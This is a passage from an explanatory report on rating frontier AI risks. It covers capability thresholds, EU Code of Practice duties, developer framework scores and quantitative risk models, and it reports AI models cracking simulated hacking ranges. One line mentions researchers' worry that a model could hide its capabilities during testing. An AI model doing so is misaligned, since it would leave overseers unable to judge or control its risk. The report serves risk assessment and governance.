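AISI's estimates of the trend also became outdated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. By May, two new models had substantially exceeded both trends.

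In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulation of a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* report that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra on every attempt it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to build it and that a model solved it the first time it was used.

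These simulations are easier than many real targets. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff responded to the attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could improve the models' results. The test therefore doesn't give a probability that any real company will be hacked, but it does show that specialists can greatly misjudge what attackers will soon be able to do and can miss an opening in their own test network.

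Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Ratings in the register might also go out of date quickly. If the likelihoods of C, D and E doubled every 4.7 months, C would turn red after about two months, D after three and a half, and E would turn yellow after eleven. This growth rate is only an illustration, because likelihood needn't rise in step with capability, defenders also use these models, and skill at hacking is weak evidence about the risk from biological weapons.

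Still, a yearly review is too slow for risks that depend on what models can do. The company should record the model version behind each estimate and rate the risk again whenever a test result changes, even between releases. AISI's two results for Mythos Preview, for example, came from two versions of the same model.

### Recording the strength of knowledge

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven and his colleagues argue that a probability always depends on the knowledge behind it, so two identical figures can deserve very different levels of trust. In 2009 Roger Flage and Aven proposed a way to grade that knowledge. It is weak if any of these is true:

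- the assumptions are strong simplifications
- data are missing or unreliable
- experts disagree
- people understand the phenomenon poorly, so that models don't exist or predict badly

It is strong if the opposite is true on every point, and medium otherwise. Aven later suggested showing the grade next to the probability and consequence in a matrix. For the example register, it might look like this:

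| Risk | Rating | Strength of knowledge | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong advice | 10, yellow | strong | many cases a year in the company's own logs |
| B: biased screening | 12, yellow | medium | claims against other companies, few of its own |
| C: data leak | 12, yellow | medium | comparable leaks, but attackers' tools change fast |
| D: large outage | 10, yellow | weak | no comparable case, little known about how agents fail |
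| E: mass-casualty attack | 5, green | weak | no cases, expert estimates 300-fold apart |

The extra column separates a green rating based on evidence from one based on a guess. Aven has also proposed that a low probability based on weak knowledge shouldn't be enough to justify accepting a risk. Under that rule, the company couldn't leave E alone just because it is green. It would have to investigate further, strengthen its safeguards or ask senior managers to accept the risk explicitly.

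A grade of "weak" doesn't show whether the true risk is higher or lower than the rating, and someone who dislikes an alarming estimate can use the label to dismiss it. The company shouldn't turn the grades into numbers and multiply them into the score, because that would add another ordinal factor to a product that already has no fixed meaning. The column also doesn't cover scenarios that nobody has listed.

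### What is still unsolved

Ziosi and colleagues sort their open problems into three kinds: questions on which scientists lack consensus, conflicts with established risk management, and methods that people agree on but don't apply well. Four of the problems bear directly on a risk like E:

| Open problem | Kind |
|---|---|
| Identifying possible events that have no precedent | conflict with established risk management |
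| Modelling risks and their connections with little past data | lack of consensus |
| Presenting estimates that people can use without hiding the uncertainty | conflict with established risk management |
| Judging a model's total risk when some risks are hard to measure and affect one another | conflict with established risk management |

For low-probability, high-severity risks, they write that expert elicitation may be necessary where past data are sparse or absent, but that researchers haven't sufficiently explored its proper use and limits for frontier AI. The Delphi study, published two months later, is one large attempt at such elicitation, and its trouble with the word "catastrophic" is an example of those limits.

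Developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time and often leave out how to judge the total risk. It isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Some established methods let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. Applying such a rule to the register might let the company accept a higher chance of E because it had eliminated thousands of chatbot errors.

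Ziosi and colleagues name who should work on each problem but deliberately offer no solutions. Their list for total risk includes developers' safety and policy teams, risk-modelling researchers, specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and standards bodies.

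## Deciding by severity or capability instead of likelihood

When nobody can justify a likelihood estimate for a risk like E, a company can decide without one. The large AI developers mostly do this for their worst risks. They describe a severe outcome, work out what capability a model would need to make it possible, and test the model for that capability. If the model has it, safeguards are required, whether the yearly chance of the outcome is 1% or one in a million.

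### How the rule works

One of the clearest published examples comes from Meta's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reproduces. Meta starts with an outcome in which an AI system breaks into a well-defended company network without human help. It then describes how the system could get into the network, find valuable data, move from machine to machine, and steal the data or demand a ransom, for much less than such services cost on the black market. The test is whether the system can solve complex hacking challenges as well as a professional, and Meta doesn't assign a probability at any step.

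Developers call the level of ability that triggers safeguards a capability threshold. To set one for E, the fictional company could ask which steps stop untrained attackers today, then give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills, with half using the model and half working without it. The company would decide in advance how large a gap between the groups would trigger safeguards, say 20 percentage points. If volunteers complete 45% of the tasks with the model and 15% without it, the gap is 30 points, and the company must add safeguards before release. It can make this decision without choosing between the assessors' estimates of 0.01% and 3%.

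A matrix can partly do this, as the EDPS grid does with its "very high" column. But a rule based on severity alone can hardly exclude anything, because someone can tell a story that links almost any product to a catastrophe. The capability test excludes products that severity alone would not.

The rule also covers only part of a register. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The register values a death at $10 million, which makes those two limits equal, and only E exceeds them. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the same value per death, its limit for damage is roughly ten times its limit for deaths. Under either definition, the company would still need another method for A to D.

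### Why developers leave likelihood out

A developer can test a model's capabilities before release, but not how many people will try to misuse it or how good the police will be at stopping them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, so the industry may not get to learn from accidents as aviation did.

A capability rule also prevents a low guess about likelihood from offsetting the severity of a catastrophe. Cohere, a Canadian developer, instead rates harms by likelihood and severity, each from low to very high, which is close to a risk matrix. It leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, partly because methods for studying their likelihood are immature. Under a capability rule, these risks would stay on the list and the company would have to test for them.

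### What a capability threshold can't rate

The yearly chance of an extra attack depends on two things, only one of which is the model's ability:

extra attacks a year = attempts a year × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it)

E's 0.2% could come from one attempt every two years and a model that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. A capability test bears on the difference in brackets. It gives no information about the number of attempts, which can change the risk a great deal:

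| Attempts | Added chance of success | Yearly chance of an extra attack | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| one every 2 years | 0.4 points | 0.2% | $4 billion |
| one every 20 years | 0.4 points | 0.02% | $400 million |
| one every 200 years | 0.4 points | 0.002% | $40 million |

The model gets the same capability rating in every row. It would also get the same rating whether the company sold it only to vetted customers or let anyone download it, although the number of attempts would probably differ. Most developers don't say they track outside changes such as falling costs and attackers' skills. Ten of the twelve in the evaluation scored 10% or less for monitoring them, and Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%.

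A threshold has the same problem as any class boundary, because a gap of 19 points triggers no safeguards and a gap of 21 triggers all of them. This is tolerable when deciding whether to require safeguards, but a threshold doesn't help decide how much to spend on E compared with another risk above its own threshold.

The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and some researchers worry that a model could hide what it can do. Five of the twelve developers scored zero on matching their tests to what real attackers could do, so a pass under those frameworks is weak evidence.

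Policies that don't score likelihood also tend to describe it in words. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "plausible", among other criteria, which is in effect a likelihood scale with two classes and no stated boundary. Anthropic's 2025 policy required safeguards that made it "highly unlikely" that attackers could consistently extract dangerous help. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, under which risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people. Under that definition, a capability is only a source of risk. A developer that sets a threshold still judges likelihood when it chooses which outcomes to list and how large a gap counts, but readers can't see that judgement.

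### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's rules for the most capable models use both approaches. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers that sign must set capability tiers, and they must also estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most advanced models). Measure 3.4 names risk scores and risk matrices among the acceptable formats:

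| Format | Example in the Code | What a reader learns about likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative risk score | "moderate" or "critical" | nothing separate from severity |
| Qualitative matrix | "unlikely" by "high" | a class, with no range unless the developer adds one |
| Quantitative matrix | a percentage range by a range of damage in euros | a range |
| Probability distribution | none | the chance of each size of loss |

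Other "adequate formats" are also allowed. The first row lets a developer that must estimate two quantities report one word, which is surprisingly weak. The Code calls for state-of-the-art estimation methods, which should make a one-word estimate hard to defend, but Measure 3.4 doesn't specify which methods qualify.

Under Measure 4.1, developers define the tiers by what a model can do. They may add its tendencies, risk estimates or other measures, but a tier doesn't need a likelihood. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, developers can't replace the tiers with another kind of criterion. Developers must still consider their risk analysis when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight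 to give an estimate of "unlikely" when the model has reached a tier.

The Code requires a safety margin, which partly addresses the worry about weak tests. The margin allows for later gains in capability, tests that understated the model's capability, and safeguards that attackers get around. If the fictional company's earlier tests had missed up to a third of the true gap, it could act at a measured gap of about 13 points instead of 20.

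Developers must also estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far, giving a range of dates or a probability distribution and stating their assumptions. This is a likelihood too, but it is much easier to check than the likelihood of E. A developer that gives a 70% chance of reaching the next cyber tier within a year will know a year later whether it did.

The estimates go into a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer has to explain its assumptions, compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full tested ability, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. This information lets officials check a rating in ways the public can't.

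The AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would be subject to these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Thresholds based on a proxy need regular revision, just as likelihood estimates do.

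Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, though following it isn't conclusive proof. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

### Enforcement since August 2026

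The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright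 and training data.

The requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, and a request doesn't establish a breach. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whose estimates it is examining or whether they are expressed as a word, a matrix or a distribution.

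The European Commission's later guidance, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published at the end of October, doesn't settle the format either. It interprets the part of the Code on who inside a company is responsible for risk.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

All three developers trigger safeguards by capability, though they define their levels with different precision.

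OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. One threshold in the version that the December 2025 evaluation covered is unusually specific. A model crosses it if it speeds up AI research so much that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Outsiders could in principle check that, but the speed of research doesn't measure the chance of harm.

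In September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. The level depends on what the model can do, not on how likely anyone is to misuse it. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which should make an attack less likely but doesn't change the level. "Critical" therefore doesn't mean the same as the red corner of a risk matrix, where likelihood and consequence are both high.

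Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed CB-2, but acknowledged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both statements can be true, because a model can pose substantial risk without crossing a threshold. A finding that a model hasn't crossed one therefore doesn't mean that the likelihood of harm is low.

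Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels mark points of "heightened risk of severe harm". One criticism in the evaluation is that the company defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". Google DeepMind described its levels for misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as exploratory, so it attached no explicit acceptance criteria to them.

OpenAI and Anthropic complicated their ratings further with clauses about marginal risk, the harm a model adds to what other companies' models already make possible. Under Anthropic's 2025 clause, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. The added harm may be smaller in that case, but the rating could then improve because the world had become more dangerous. Several developers reasoning this way could also each call their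 own contribution small.

Anthropic replaced that policy with a third version in February 2026, so the 2025 text, including its marginal-risk clause, may not match the current rules.

### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic also rates some risks in words. It rated misalignment risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Opus 5.5 in September.

If both words come from the same scale and refer to the same event, period and safeguards, a reader can infer that Anthropic considered the later model riskier, but not by how much. One step up would mean roughly ten times the risk on a scale with tenfold steps and five times on the UK register's scale. If the words have no numerical ranges, the step could reflect only a slight loss of confidence after a worrying test.

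It also matters whether "low" describes the likelihood or the whole risk, since E has a low likelihood but the largest expected loss in the register.

The UK Ministry of Defence gives examples of risk ratings at three levels of precision. The least precise uses only words. A semi-quantitative rating might be "likely to occur once per year on one site", with a single death as the severity. A fully quantitative rating gives ranges for likelihood and severity, such as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 a year on one site, with between 1 and 10 fatalities and weighted injuries. Even the semi-quantitative rating includes a period, a population and an outcome, the minimum needed to compare two system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with their models).

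When a card rates a risk "low" and also gives a probability range and defines the event, readers can compare the rating with other estimates and later check whether it held up. Two developers' "low" ratings aren't comparable on the word alone. Without a range or a defined event, the useful information is in the evidence around the rating, including which tests the developer ran, what it assumed about safeguards and what would have changed its mind.

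Developers have a reason to prefer words to numbers. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a number would make a violation easier to prove. The EU Code also accepts a one-word score, so the law gives developers only a weak incentive to use numbers.

### The December 2025 evaluation

The evaluation cited throughout this section is the most detailed public check on these frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored twelve developers on 65 criteria, which made 780 separate ratings. One researcher proposed scores for three of the four areas and a second for governance, then two others reviewed them all. Each criterion could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". These are some of the results:

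| Developer | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% |

Risk analysis and evaluation, the area closest to rating, has the lowest achievable score under current practices. A developer that copied the best practice on every criterion would score only 39% in this area, so the weakness isn't just that some companies lag behind others.

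None of the twelve developers published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, and only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios. Eight scored 10% or less on numerical risk thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them. A capability rule depends on those safeguards working, so this gap is at least as serious as the missing likelihoods.

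The scores are weighted averages of judgements on an uneven scale, where the step from no mention to a bare mention counts for as much as the step from 90% to 100%. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI therefore means almost nothing. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, used broader evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

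The researchers assessed only what companies promise in their frameworks. They didn't score system cards, internal practice or the quality of the processes described, so a company with strict thresholds and one with lax thresholds could get the same mark.

The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where analysts estimate probabilities from long records. Developers that deliberately chose capability thresholds were bound to score badly on criteria that require a probability, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational, so a low score doesn't prove carelessness. But the Code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, requires a probability estimate alongside the capability tiers. The AI Office can now ask all three for the estimates that their public frameworks lacked.

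## Replacing a cell with a quantitative risk model

The EU Code allows a risk estimate to be a probability distribution but gives no example. The fictional company could produce one for E, the mass-casualty attack, by splitting the attack's 0.2% yearly chance into factors, giving each factor a range and combining the ranges. This takes an afternoon for a rough version or months for a thorough one.

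### Splitting the 0.2%

Suppose the assessors agree on three estimates:

- Someone attempts a mass-casualty attack with the AI model's help about once every five years, or 0.2 times a year.
- In 10% of attempts the help is decisive, meaning that the attackers would have got stuck without it.
- Of those attempts, 10% succeed.

Multiplying them gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year. An event tree lays out the same calculation as branches that start from the attempt:

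| Branch | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Help decisive, attack succeeds | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Help decisive, attack fails | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Help not decisive | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |

The rows add up to 0.2, so the tree accounts for every attempt. The last row may include attacks that would have succeeded without the AI model. They kill just as many people, but the company leaves them out of E because the model didn't cause them.

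Other splits give the same total, but the most useful split has a separate source of evidence for each factor. Intelligence agencies know something about attempts, laboratory trials with volunteers can measure how much the help matters, and past attacks give a rough idea of how often determined groups fail.

Splitting also helps people find out what they disagree about. The company's most relaxed assessor put E at 0.01% and its most worried one put it at 3%. Their reasoning might look like this:

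| Factor | Relaxed assessor | Worried assessor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Help is decisive | 2% | 25% | 12.5 |
| Attack then succeeds | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| E | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |

The second factor accounts for the largest part of the gap, and a laboratory trial could narrow that part. The company would learn more from the trial than from another workshop about the cell.

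### Putting a range on each factor

Now suppose the assessors are 90% sure that each of their estimates is within a factor of three of the true value. Attempts could be as rare as one in 15 years or as common as three in five years, and each of the two probabilities could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

A lognormal distribution suits ranges like these. The logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so being three times too high is as likely as being three times too low. On a bell curve, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so each factor's standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is:

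σ = ln 3 ÷ 1.645 = 0.668

If the errors in the three factors are independent, their variances add up:

total σ = 0.668 × √3 = 1.157

The 90% range for E then runs from 0.03% to 1.3% a year, a factor of e^(1.645 × 1.157), or about 6.7, either side of 0.2%. The spread is less than 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) each way because the assessors are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction on all three factors.

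The company can get the same answer without the algebra with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values together and repeats this 100,000 times. The analyst sorts the results from lowest to highest and reads off the 5,000th and the 95,000th as the ends of the 90% range. This also works for distributions that have no convenient formula.

The average of all the draws is about 0.39%, nearly twice the central estimate. The range is symmetrical in multiples but not in percentage points. Being wrong by a factor of 6.7 in one direction takes E down by 0.17 points, while being wrong by the same factor in the other direction takes it up by 1.14 points, so the high draws pull the average up more than the low ones pull it down. For a lognormal distribution the relationship is exact:

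mean = central estimate × e^(σ²/2) = 0.2% × 1.95 = 0.39%

Expected loss depends on the mean. If the assessors meant 0.2% as the middle of such a range, E's expected loss is $7.8 billion a year, and the $4 billion in the register is too low.

The errors may not be independent. A person who is too worried about AI will probably set all three factors too high. In the extreme case, where all three errors always move together, the 27-fold range comes back:

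| | Independent errors | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range for E | 0.03% to 1.3% | 0.007% to 5.4% |
| Mean | 0.39% | about 1.5% |
| Expected loss a year | $7.8 billion | about $30 billion |
| Chance that E belongs in the 1–5% class or higher | 8% | 21% |

The truth is probably somewhere between the columns, which would give E an 8% to 21% chance of belonging in a yellow cell on the register's grid. On the tenfold grid, almost every draw puts E in a red cell, so the company can stop arguing about the rating and decide what to do.

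This form also makes a safeguard's effect measurable. If a new filter halved the chance that the AI model's help is decisive, E's expected loss would halve too, falling by $3.9 billion a year on the independent version, but its risk score would stay at 5.

### When one factor depends on another

A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with a table for each factor that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the factors pointing to it. It can account for the possibility that the attackers most likely to succeed are the least likely to need help. Simply multiplying probabilities would leave this out.

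Suppose that skilled groups make a fifth of the attempts and amateurs make the rest:

| | Skilled groups | Amateurs | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 20% | 80% | |
| Help is decisive | 2% | 12% | 10% |
| Attack succeeds | 34% | 4% | 10% |
| Both | 0.68% | 0.48% | 0.52% |

The averages in the second and third rows are both 10%, and multiplying them gives 1%. The correct figure is 0.52%, because the attempts in which help is decisive come mostly from amateurs, who usually fail. E would then be about 0.1% a year, half the company's estimate. If the AI model instead mainly helped skilled groups, the product of the averages would be too low.

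Investigators can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If they learn that the help was decisive in an attempt, the probability that a skilled group made that attempt falls from 20% to 4%.

### From one loss to a curve

The factors so far cover only E's likelihood. For the consequences, IEC 31010 describes the F-N diagram, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of events that kill at least a given number of people (N). Engineers use it for dams, chemical plants and other places where one accident can kill many people.

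It separates the two versions of E that share a cell, one in which every attack kills 200,000 people and one in which most kill 10,000 and a tenth kill 1.91 million:

| Deaths, at least | First version, yearly chance | Second version, yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1 million | 0 | 0.02% |

A regulator can draw a line on the diagram and treat anything above it as intolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gave one point on such a line in 2001, when it said that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its yearly chance is above one in 5,000. If the tolerable chance falls in proportion to the deaths, the limit for an event that kills 200,000 is one in 20 million a year. E is 40,000 times more likely than that. The executive had single plants in mind, and extending its line this far is a stretch,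 but doing so allows E to be compared with risks that regulators already judge, which a green cell does not.

### A method for AI risks

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the developers' frameworks, and several partners published three linked papers on building such models for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* makes the general case that a risk model needs both scenarios, to avoid gaps, and estimates, to settle trade-offs. A score on a capability test should be an input to the model, and the output should be in units of likelihood and harm.

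The procedure is in the second paper. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the harm from a success.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, from past cases where there are any.
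4. Pick an indicator for each factor, usually an AI benchmark.
5. Ask experts what each factor would become if an AI model could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

Step 5 is the main innovation. For each of about five levels of difficulty, the experts answer a question such as "if this is the hardest task an AI model can solve, how likely is a criminal group to manage this step with its help?" They don't rate a particular product, so the estimates can be reused. When a new AI model comes out, the company looks up its score and uses the estimates for that level. Suppose the experts had agreed that help from a model at level three of a laboratory-skills test is decisive in 10% of attempts, and help from one at level four in 25%. A new model that reached level four would then raise E from 0.2% to 0.5% as soon as it was tested,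 without another round of elicitation.

Modellers must judge how finely to split a scenario. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark. But Murray and colleagues warn that every added step commits the model to particular pathways, while an expert asked a broad question can allow for routes that nobody wrote down. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so the combined estimate may not match any coherent attack.

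If attackers must complete every step, the risk model multiplies the steps' probabilities. If they can try several routes and need only one to work, the chance of success is one minus the chance that all of them fail, so independent routes with chances of 30% and 20% give 44%. If choosing one route rules out the others, the risk model must also include the chance that attackers choose each route.

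In a 2025 framework for AI-enabled cyberattacks, Rodriguez and colleagues focused on resources instead of probability. They looked for steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources and asked how much AI reduces the time and money those steps need. For a step with no record of successes and failures, time and money may be easier to estimate than probability. But using those estimates to update E's expected loss requires another judgement, about how many more people would attempt an attack that took fewer resources.

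### Nine cyberattack scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply this method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, building risk models for nine scenarios. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting invoices by phishing to a state agency stealing weapons designs, and include ransomware, data theft and sabotage of power grids.

Their worked example is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, without AI:

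| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups of about ten people | 10 |
| Attacks per group a year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million |
| Expected damage | about $102 million a year |

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps, including moving from one machine to others (65%) and encrypting the victim's files (80%). As a check, they estimated each group's ransom income at about $2.1 million a year and scaled it up to all the criminals in the trade. That gave $600 million, against a published estimate of $813 million for worldwide ransom payments in 2024. The agreement is reassuring, though the published estimate is also uncertain. Security firms' figures for the average ransom payment differed about fivefold, from roughly $550,000 to $2.73 million.

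To estimate the effect of AI, they used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for the small-company ransomware scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists for all nine scenarios, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

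In the ransomware scenario, the AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the AI's. The other eight scenarios use only AI estimates, so they may understate the risk if the human experts are right.

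With AI at the level of October 2025, the calculated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues say it fell because the simulated specialists thought AI tools might hinder expert attackers, and because they often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI.

The second reason is a flaw in the calculation. The company's independent version of E has a central estimate of 0.2% and a mean of 0.39%. If a new group of assessors raised the central estimate to 0.3% but expressed no uncertainty, their mean would also be 0.3%. E's expected loss would then drop by almost a quarter, even though they thought an attack more likely. Anyone comparing two versions of a risk model should check whether the ranges changed as well as the estimates.

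The human experts had lapses too. One gave a value three times lower than the estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate, and another gave the same answer for every difficulty level. A workshop that recorded only a matrix cell would have hidden both lapses.

In some scenarios the increases came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The researchers also paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let criminals attack bigger organisations. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed signs for power companies.

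Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the results can help people compare and prioritise risks. The flaw with the ranges affects comparisons too, so this is a little generous. Their October 2025 baseline is also old, since AI models beat AISI's hardest hacking simulation in 2026. Their higher setting, which assumes an AI model that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks, may be more relevant, and they found significantly higher total risk there.

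### Scenarios priced by underwriters

The cyber scenarios rely on past crimes, but E has no past cases to draw on. For situations like this, Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation", in which one team writes detailed catastrophe stories, insurance underwriters price them, and decision-makers combine the results. The process then repeats.

The precedent is American terrorism insurance, where a federal programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One scenario is a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, detonated in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specifies the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers estimate the property damage, the lost business and the medical costs of injured workers.

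This kind of detail would improve the entry for E. An underwriter who reads "mass-casualty attack" has to guess the place, the number of people exposed and how fast hospitals respond, and two underwriters will guess differently.

The precedent is only partial, though. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate what an attack would cost them but not how likely it is, and E's likelihood is harder to estimate than its consequence. Insurers also count only the losses their policies cover. Under the Atlanta scenario, they can limit workers' compensation to medical expenses, whereas the company counts every death at $10 million.

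To show how the stories would feed into a total, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected total is the yearly rate times the number of years times the average loss. For E over ten years, at 0.2% a year, that is 0.002 × 10 × $2 trillion, or $40 billion. In the simplest version of the model, Z has an exponential distribution, so only about one loss in 22,000 exceeds ten times the average. That would be far too optimistic if catastrophic losses have a fat tail, and the paper's own analysis uses a more general process.

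They conclude that the story-writers and the underwriters should work independently, that teams should study several kinds of risk in parallel, and that stories should include causes and countermeasures. Independence is sensible, since someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story will tend to find it likely. They also expect the process to calm some fears, because the underwriters have to give a frightening story an explicit and possibly tiny probability. The support for all this is mathematical, and only a trial could show whether underwriters can give useful probabilities for AI catastrophes.

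### A quantitative assessment that ends in a matrix

Probabilistic risk assessment is the nuclear industry's method for working out how combinations of failures could lead to an accident and how likely each combination is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapted it to AI in a 2025 paper. An assessor goes through an AI model's capabilities, knowledge and access to look for hazards, traces the pathways from each hazard to harm, and estimates the chance of each pathway in three parts:

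P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the company put these at 50%, 4% a year and 10%, E would again come to 0.2%.

The assessment still ends in a matrix. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the assessor places the result in bands that span orders of magnitude, then reads the rating from a matrix with ten levels. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. This matrix is much better than the register's because each band has defined odds and the scale goes high enough to distinguish E from D. The analysis behind the cell is also recorded.

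But a single cell would still leave out the spread. E's 90% range, from 0.03% to 1.3%, overlaps three tenfold bands. A reader who saw only the middle band would miss the 27% chance that E belongs in a lower band and the 8% chance that it belongs in a higher one. The company could avoid this by printing the range next to the rating. Murray and colleagues raise a different concern, that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

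### Unchecked inputs and false precision

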